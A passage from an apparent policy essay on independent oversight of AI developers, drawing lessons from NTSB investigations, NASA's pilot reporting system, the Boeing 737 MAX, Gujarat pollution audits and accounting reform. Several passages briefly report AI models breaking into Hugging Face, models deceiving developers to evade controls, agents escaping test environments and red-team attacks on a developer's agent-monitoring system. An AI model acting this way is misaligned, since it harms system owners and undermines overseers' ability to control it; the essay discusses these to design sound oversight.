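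A major investigation usually has four stages:

1. Investigators collect the wreckage, recorders and documents. They can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas, so a company can't simply refuse.
2. The board admits organizations with useful expertise as "parties". The FAA always takes part in aviation cases, and the airline, the manufacturer and the unions usually join it. They send engineers and pilots, but may not send lawyers or insurers.
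3. The parties help establish the facts and may propose conclusions. NTSB staff write the analysis without them.
4. The board's members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause and issue recommendations.

Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Investigators' factual reports, which don't include the board's conclusions, are admissible, so injured people can still use much of the evidence to claim compensation. This seems a fair compromise because it keeps people from fighting the lawsuit during the investigation, but doesn't hide what happened.

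Companies have reasons to cooperate beyond the threat of a subpoena. An aircraft manufacturer that joins the investigation learns early whether its other planes have the same fault, and it can correct investigators who misunderstand its design. The board's conclusions also won't reach a jury. The board can take these advantages away. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in California after the company publicly discussed the causes, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. Either way, Tesla lost its place in the investigation but still had to provide evidence.

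The arrangement gives companies some influence because their engineers, unlike the families' representatives, help gather the facts. But those engineers know the machine best, and the NTSB's findings about Boeing suggest that a party can't easily steer the result.

The board can use the same methods on autonomous systems, and Raji and colleagues note that it has already analyzed crashes of self-driving cars. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The board found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, a finding useful to every company building such cars.

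### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The NTSB can't require anyone to follow its recommendations. The transportation secretary must respond to them within 90 days but may reject them. Recipients have nevertheless carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed.

The figure is lower for aviation in some recent data. In 2025 the board's aviation office closed 17 recommendations as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had ended in unacceptable action, or in a new recommendation after another crash. The overall percentage also gives the same weight to a new training leaflet as to a redesigned airspace.

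The Washington collision led to quick and slow responses. In March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route when planes were using certain runways. Homendy (2026), the board's chair, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether three days after the board published its report. The final investigation produced 50 recommendations, and six months later the NTSB complained that many serious safety gaps remained. On December 7, 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another* (2026) that key lawmakers had agreed on a compromise bill. The bill would require aircraft in crowded airspace to carry equipment that helps pilots locate other aircraft nearby, with an exception for high-security missions.

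Binding recommendations would sometimes bring faster repairs, but they would also turn the investigation board into a regulator. It would have to weigh the cost of each proposal, and companies would fight its findings much harder. It makes more sense to keep the recommendations advisory and have a separate regulator that can enforce the good ones. The United States has no such regulator for AI at present, so an American board's recommendations would go mostly to the companies and Congress.

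### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

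The FAA started a national reporting program in 1975, but soon recognized that people wouldn't confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them. It asked NASA, which does aeronautics research and has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Anyone involved in aviation, including mechanics and flight attendants, can send in a report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may call the sender with questions. NASA removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form as proof of filing, and destroys the original after processing. The FAA pays for the system but is not allowed to try to find out who wrote a report.

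The sender also gets limited protection from penalties. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
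- The person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

A careless pilot therefore can't keep using the system as an excuse, and someone who causes a crash gets no protection. Such limited protection is much easier to defend than general immunity.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally gets more than 10,000, for a total of more than 2.3 million. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the fixes are small. For example, after an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

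Airlines run internal reporting programs too, and the FAA gives some protection to employees who use them. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that a company may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad, and that other companies learn nothing from the reports unless it shares them. An AI developer's internal safety hotline has the same weaknesses.

### The warnings about Reagan National

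ASRS held detailed warnings about the danger in Washington years before the 2025 collision. Copp, Sisak and Kessler (2025), in *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision*, found a 2013 report in which an air traffic controller called the helicopter operation "an abomination". In 2015 a jet's crew had to swerve to avoid a helicopter after controllers told them to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. Controllers made the same change just before the fatal collision. A helicopter on the route at its maximum recommended height over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a plane approaching runway 33.

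The reports couldn't show how often planes and helicopters came close to each other at Reagan National Airport. *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades* (Christie, 2025) counts at least 15 reports of aircraft flying alarmingly close there since 1991. Flight-tracking data that Homendy cites recorded 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025. The two counts use different criteria, and NASA's public database contains only the reports NASA selected for full analysis, but anyone relying on the reports alone would still have badly underestimated the danger.

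The FAA warns that ASRS data shouldn't generally be used to determine trends, because NASA doesn't verify most reports and many people never file one. Reports could rise because flying has become more dangerous, or because a union has reminded its members about the form. Reports are more useful for understanding why something went wrong than for counting how often it did, which is better done with automatic records.

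The FAA had both kinds of evidence about Reagan National and still missed the pattern. Homendy said the agency could have used the data at any time and called its failure "stronger than an oversight", according to FlightGlobal. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports testimony that the agency mostly reviewed close encounters individually for rule violations. The board also heard that the agency's air traffic staff feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. An office that collects AI incidents will therefore need analysts who look for patterns, and somebody outside the office should check whether it acts on what they find.

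### Reporting rules for cars and AI models

Rules for autonomous systems rely more on compulsory reports from companies. Since 2021, an order from NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, has required companies with automated driving systems to report crashes. These reports are more complete than voluntary ones, but companies don't have to report their mileage under the order. A company with 50 crashes could be safer than one with 5 if its cars drive a hundred times as far. NHTSA could fix this by requiring companies to report mileage too.

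| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order, as amended in 2025 | Serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or hit a pedestrian | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
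| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the riskiest models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The deadlines are reasonable, but the definitions matter more. California's law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, nobody was physically hurt, so that part of the definition wouldn't apply. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes behavior in tests designed to provoke such deception, and a company could argue that the exclusion applies. The European code is better here because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured.

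California's definition leaves out many incidents of the kind that made aviation reporting valuable, near misses in which no one was hurt, such as the United crew's in 1974. AI laws should require developers to report any case in which a model gets out of a test environment or enters someone else's system without permission, regardless of the damage.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to the aviation model. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. They can enter premises, seize evidence and demand information. The transport secretary appoints them, so they are formally less independent than the NTSB. But Britain's air accident investigators also work within the transport department, and they have a good reputation.

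The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold what it must provide. The people responsible can go to prison for up to two years, or up to 14 if the offense is linked to a death or serious injury. These offenses address conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging from its crash reports. Severe penalties for concealment fit well with blame-free investigation, which only needs to protect people who admit their mistakes. The government has planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how willing prosecutors will be to use these powers.

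### When only the developer can see the failure

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes within five months made it obvious that something was wrong with the plane. AI failures can be much harder to notice. If a chatbot gives ten thousand people slightly dangerous advice about their medicines, the evidence is spread over ten thousand private conversations, and the few people who fall ill may never suspect the chatbot. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may detect the intrusion without learning that an AI was responsible. The developer's logs could reveal the cause in both cases, but a reporting law does little if the developer doesn't look at its logs or decides that what it found doesn't count as a reportable incident.

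This is the strongest objection to relying on investigation for AI, and an investigation board alone wouldn't answer it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed such a board, the National Algorithms Safety Board, in 2016. Ouyang describes a proposal by Elizabeth Bondi-Kelly and colleagues for an independent body like the NTSB to examine health AI that malfunctions. They also suggest limited immunity for people who report unsafe tools, and they note that Congress took decades to build the aviation system.

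The United States has already tried something similar for software. The government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. In a harsh 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read officials' email through the company's systems. But the board had no subpoena power and belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed all its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another major hack. An AI board should have its own statute, fixed terms for its members and the power to demand logs.

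An independent investigator would also need logs of what the AI agents did. Airliners must carry recorders, and investigators would learn far less from a crash if airlines could erase the recordings. Developers should have to record their agents' actions in detail, especially during tests, keep those records for a set period, and preserve them once they suspect an incident. Storing every customer's conversations would create serious privacy problems, so the requirement should start with the developer's own agents.

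Employees are the other people likely to know about a hidden failure, but copying the ASRS bargain wouldn't help them much. It works for pilots because they worry about losing their licenses, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. AI engineers worry instead about being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so they need protection from their employer more than from the government. Removing names from reports may not be enough either, since a company can easily guess who sent one if only five people knew about the problem.

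SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly covers those who assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who sees an agent break out deserves the same protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would cover workers more broadly. Either measure would work better alongside a neutral office that collects reports from every developer and warns the others, as NASA does for airlines.

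Outside researchers can find failures that a developer has missed or ignored. Raji and colleagues credit outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of bias and harm in algorithms, and list legal immunity and protection from retaliation among the privileges an audit system can offer. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which developers would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or close their accounts. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter supporting the idea.

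Researchers who test AI systems have limited legal protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers someone testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous medical advice. Congress could extend the protection to AI safety research and bar lawsuits against researchers who follow published rules, such as reporting serious flaws privately before making them public and not collecting other people's data.

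Account closures are harder to address, because a developer must be able to block people who claim to be researchers while trying to build a weapon. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or giving researchers a way to appeal. Independent vetting seems the better starting point, because a researcher who appeals to the developer still depends on the company under examination.

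## Whether an inspector chosen and paid by the company can be trusted

The Illinois act, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord all let an AI developer choose and pay its own inspector. Such an inspector can still be honest, but the record of other industries suggests that this depends mostly on whether somebody else checks the inspector's work and can punish a false report. Rules against obvious conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the client, are not enough by themselves.

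### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose an auditor expects to lose business worth 100 if it reports that a client has failed, and would pay a penalty of 500 if it were caught lying. Lying saves the auditor 100 but costs it, on average, 500 times the chance of detection. An auditor that cares only about money will therefore be honest only if the chance of detection exceeds 20 percent.

| Situation | Business lost by honesty | Penalty for lying | Chance of detection needed |
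|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| The client can't easily dismiss the auditor | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| The penalty doubles | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| A caught liar loses only this client | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Most auditors presumably care about more than money, so the real thresholds are probably lower, but the table still helps compare remedies. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company reduces the first number, fines and lost licenses raise the second, and checking the auditor's work raises the chance of detection.

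### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best test of these remedies, a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not keep a client for more than three years in a row. But nobody checked their work much. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, although doing one properly at a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably making up the numbers.

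The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and divided them at random. The old system continued for 240 of them, and the other 233 got new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
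3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

**False reports.** Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for boiler dust, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within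 the limit.

The new rules cut these false passes by about 80 percent, but auditors working under the rules still reported suspiciously many dust readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about the plants under the new rules. So the false reports didn't come from a lack of skill or equipment. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives changed what these firms reported, even though earlier research cited by Duflo and colleagues had suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

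Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants slightly over a limit probably had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported honestly, because the regulator rarely took harsh action against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

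The same researchers also tested extra government inspections and gave preliminary results in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Doubling inspections from about two a year to four led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution, which the researchers attribute to the many steps between an inspection and a penalty. Adding inspectors, even public ones, may achieve little if the violations they find have no consequences.

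Every plant in the reformed group got all the rules, because 473 plants were too few to test each rule separately. The results therefore can't show how much each rule contributed. The rules also probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business, even with some back-checks. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

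Two comparisons give some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. The Gujarat study therefore does not prove that random assignment or back-checks would work without the other parts.

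The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the gains could shrink over time, for instance if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### How Boeing's employees acted for the FAA

The FAA approves the design of every American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. This is called delegation, and it brings the inspector even closer to the company than hiring an auditor does. Certification of a new design works roughly like this:

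1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them.
2. The company produces the analyses and carries out the tests.
3. The FAA, or a company employee authorized to act for it, decides whether the evidence satisfies each rule.
4. The FAA certifies the design, and a separate group in the agency decides what training pilots need.

The FAA delegates certification work because it doesn't have enough engineers, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. When the agency was certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could act on its behalf, while the FAA office overseeing them had around 40 people. The FAA used to appoint such engineers itself, and they dealt with the agency directly. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported through Boeing's managers.

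The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

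According to the House transportation committee's report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's authorized employees asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design still relied on one. Several authorized employees knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and that the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within 4 seconds. None of these employees told the FAA about the test.

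Boeing also asked the FAA's training group to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the group agreed without knowing that the software had become more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for training said they didn't. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

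Boeing had a strong reason to play down MCAS. Airlines didn't want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required it. An authorized employee who raised a problem that led to more training would have upset the managers who set that employee's pay. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

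Delegation can work, since the FAA has relied on it for decades while flying became extremely safe. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the agency itself also failed, because information that reached one FAA office didn't reach the others. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA would probably have examined the plane's MCAS flight-control software more closely if its technical staff had fully understood it. The strongest lesson is that a regulator shouldn't delegate the review of a new and dangerous feature before its own staff understand how it works.

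Congress largely adopted that lesson in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law:

- makes the FAA review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating the work on them
- requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA
- gives the FAA the power to approve the individuals a manufacturer selects to act for it
- bans managers from interfering with those employees, with fines for violations

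In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing had reorganized the unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish these employees through their salaries or by putting them higher on the list for layoffs. The panel also found that what senior managers said about safety didn't match what other employees believed. The Alaska Airlines accident a month earlier resulted from missing bolts, a manufacturing failure, so it doesn't show that the new rules on design approval had failed.

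In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume the final safety approval of some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. Alternating is a sensible way to restore delegation because the agency can compare the faults each group finds. An AI regulator could do the same before letting a developer's staff take over any official check.

### The PIP breast implants

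In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices. National authorities approve these certifiers, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system for breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone that no authority had approved for that use. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined, according to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a case brought by a German patient. Records of silicone purchases could have exposed the fraud. French inspectors uncovered it in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women, possibly more, had received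 PIP implants.

PIP deceived TÜV, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit, so the case doesn't clearly show that TÜV ignored bad results to keep a customer. But TÜV had little commercial reason to look harder, because a certifier that demanded surprise visits and purchase records would have been more expensive and more irritating than its competitors.

The law didn't give TÜV much reason to check more closely either. The European court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules. German courts rejected the patient's claim, while French appeal courts found TÜV negligent in 2021. European rules now require a surprise visit at least once every five years and tests of sample devices, but manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier. Surprise visits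 can catch the kind of fraud PIP committed, but one every five years seems too few.

### Company accounts after Enron

American accounting has been a large test of whether oversight can make a paid auditor more honest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Reporting that Enron's accounts were misleading would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed the following year, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

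Until 2002, accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of that year created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar individual accountants. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required audit firms to replace the lead partner on an audit every five years, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. But the company still pays its auditor, and it can keep the same firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued for making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress declined to require it.

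Comparing the years before and after 2002 doesn't prove much. Corrections to published accounts rose until 2006 and then fell sharply, but the rise could reflect better detection. Lamoreaux (2016) made a better comparison in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the finding fits with the evidence from Gujarat that auditors behave better when somebody can check their work, and here the clients were still paying them.

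Inspecting auditors hasn't solved the problem. In 2023 the PCAOB found that in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed, the firm hadn't collected enough evidence to support its opinion, and in 2024 the figure was 39 percent. These are poor results after twenty years of inspections, although the board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Weak evidence also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

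Audit firms also have a reason to find out which of their audits will be inspected, and they can learn this by hiring the inspector's former staff. A back-check is much less useful if the auditor knows about it beforehand. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over some of those audits to improve the paperwork. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

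### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use AI software to score or rank job applicants to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and compares each rate with that of the group selected most often. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the software, or hold a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and no result counts as a failure under the law.

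*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that 18 of 391 employers, or about 5 percent, had published an audit on their websites. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is ignoring the law or doesn't use such software.

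New York City did not review companies very thoroughly. City officials looked at 32 companies and found one problem. In a December 2025 audit that was in effect a back-check of the city's work, the New York State Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

The penalties are also small, with a maximum of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, though each day can count separately. Publishing a bad result could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, so an employer might reasonably prefer to risk a fine. Independence rules for auditors don't remove that incentive. A law has to make publishing an audit cheaper than avoiding it, and the city's law probably does the opposite for an employer that expects a bad result.

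### What the AI plans contain

None of the three American plans for frontier AI includes the whole Gujarat package.

| Remedy | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No | No | No |
| Pay from a common pool | No | No | No |
| Back-checks | No | Only if the Under Secretary orders one | No |
| Penalties for a dishonest auditor | None in the act | Loss of the license | None announced |

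The accord is the weakest. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is right. Under the accord, a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then be paid to judge whether they work.

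The Illinois General Assembly addressed the most obvious conflicts of interest by banning the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and by banning payments that depend on the audit's results. These are good rules, but a developer can obey both and still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, so the auditor may still worry about losing future work. Gujarat's written rules were stricter and included a limit on how long an auditor could keep a client, but its auditors still produced false reports.

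The act's fines also apply to developers. An auditor who signed a false report might face a lawsuit or prosecution under other laws, but the act adds no penalty. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have penalized such an auditor.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its license, but that penalty may not be enough to deter false reports in a market with few customers. Suppose a verifier has two clients, each worth 100. Reporting a failure costs it one client, or 100. If it lies and the government catches it, it loses its license and both clients, or 200. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if the verifier expects a chance of detection above 50 percent. With ten such clients, the threshold would be only 10 percent, because losing its license would cost it 1,000. A fine of 300 for a knowingly false report would lower the two-client verifier's threshold to 20 percent.

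The bill's government-ordered reassessments could provide that chance of detection, but only if verifiers expect them. The Under Secretary should have to order them for a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. If officials could order reassessments but rarely did, that power would have little effect on what verifiers write.

AI assessments are harder to back-check than dust readings, which have a right answer. Two honest experts can disagree widely about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so a different second opinion doesn't prove that anyone lied, and punishing every disagreement would encourage verifiers to copy one another. Back-checks would work better on the factual parts of an assessment, such as whether the verifier ran the tests it described, whether the results are accurate, and whether staff followed the procedures in the developer's framework.

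Rerunning a test on a model could be easier than returning to a factory, if the developer keeps the exact version that the verifier examined. Developers change their systems so often that this version may otherwise be gone within weeks. Laws that require audits should also require developers to keep it until the period for back-checks ends.

The number of checks matters too. A Gujarat auditor who invented five readings had about a 67 percent chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them, if they chose each reading independently. A verifier that writes only two reports a year gives the government far fewer chances to catch a false one. If officials recheck one report in five and would spot a false one only half the time, a false report has a 10 percent chance of being caught. Rechecking a few tests from every report would be better than redoing one whole report in five.

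Illinois could easily pay auditors from a pool funded by developers. According to Levi and colleagues, the state's act already allows it to cover the cost of running the law by charging fees divided among large developers. Legislators could have auditors' fees collected the same way. Developers would still bear the cost, but none of them could reward an auditor for a favorable report or bargain for a cheap and shallow one.

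Random assignment is harder to pass into law. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. The United States came close in 2010, when the Senate voted 64–35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to some complex financial products. The final law instead required a study of the plan, which regulators never adopted.

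If legislators won't take the choice of auditor away from developers, they could at least require them to disclose dismissals. American listed companies must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements, and the departing auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would cost almost nothing and make it harder for a developer to quietly dismiss a critical auditor.

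### Whether random assignment would waste scarce experts

The main practical objection to assigning verifiers at random is that few people can assess a frontier model. A verifier may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and that knowledge becomes much less useful if a lottery sends the verifier to another company the next year. A lottery could also give a biological-weapons assessment to a firm that mostly knows cybersecurity.

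These are good objections to assigning inspectors purely at random. Gujarat's auditors did similar work at similar plants, most of them textile factories, so it didn't matter much which auditor went to which plant. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest assignments longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing.

A regulator could keep most of the benefit of random assignment by drawing only from firms qualified for the particular job and making each assignment last three years. With three verifiers and six developers, each verifier would get two developers, and neither could dismiss it during the term. A developer could object to a verifier for a stated reason, such as close ties to a competitor, but the regulator would decide. A verifier would still have some reason to please the developer, because its staff may hope to work there one day. Random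 assignment doesn't remove that conflict, so staff would still need to observe a waiting period before taking such a job.

For some work, replacing assessors even every three years would be wasteful, because an embedded assessor becomes more useful with each year spent inside a developer. The regulator could leave that person in place and take over only the decisions about pay and dismissal, while someone else rechecks the work. Universities could do some of these checks, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. They would need only enough experts to repeat a random sample of the tests, not to assess every developer.

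## How much outsiders must see, and whether secrets can be kept

An honest inspector can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company decides what the inspector sees. NHTSA's officials had no reason to protect Cruise, but they missed that its car had dragged a pedestrian because the video reached them over a bad connection. AI developers have better reasons than Cruise did to withhold information, since a thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards. But drug and nuclear regulators have handled valuable secrets for decades, and most of their methods would work for AI.

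### What each kind of access reveals

An outsider can examine an AI developer in at least six ways:

| Access to | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model, by asking it questions | Whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help | What the model could do if someone got around its safeguards |
| The model without its safeguards | The worst it could do if the safeguards failed | Whether the safeguards work |
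| Its internal workings, including its written reasoning | Signs that it suspects a test or is hiding something | Anything researchers can't yet interpret |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded bad behavior, and whether the company has undisclosed models | How people use the finished system |
| Internal use | What AI agents do on the company's own systems, and whether its monitoring catches them | Why managers accepted a risk |
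| Staff and decisions | Who raised a warning and who overruled it | Facts that nobody recorded and staff don't mention |

Until recently, most outside testers questioned a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model.

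METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has worked inside the companies and found weaknesses in those procedures that nobody could have found by asking Claude or ChatGPT questions. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. It found more in a similar exercise at OpenAI in October.

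Documents can be just as revealing. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that conclusion with the help of non-public material, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and too crude to support the conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. The survey's flaws still matter because the same method could lead Anthropic to a wrong conclusion about a more capable model.

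A company's public account can also be more reassuring than its private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was probably accurate, but only readers of the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

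### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers can tell a quick test from a thorough audit:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
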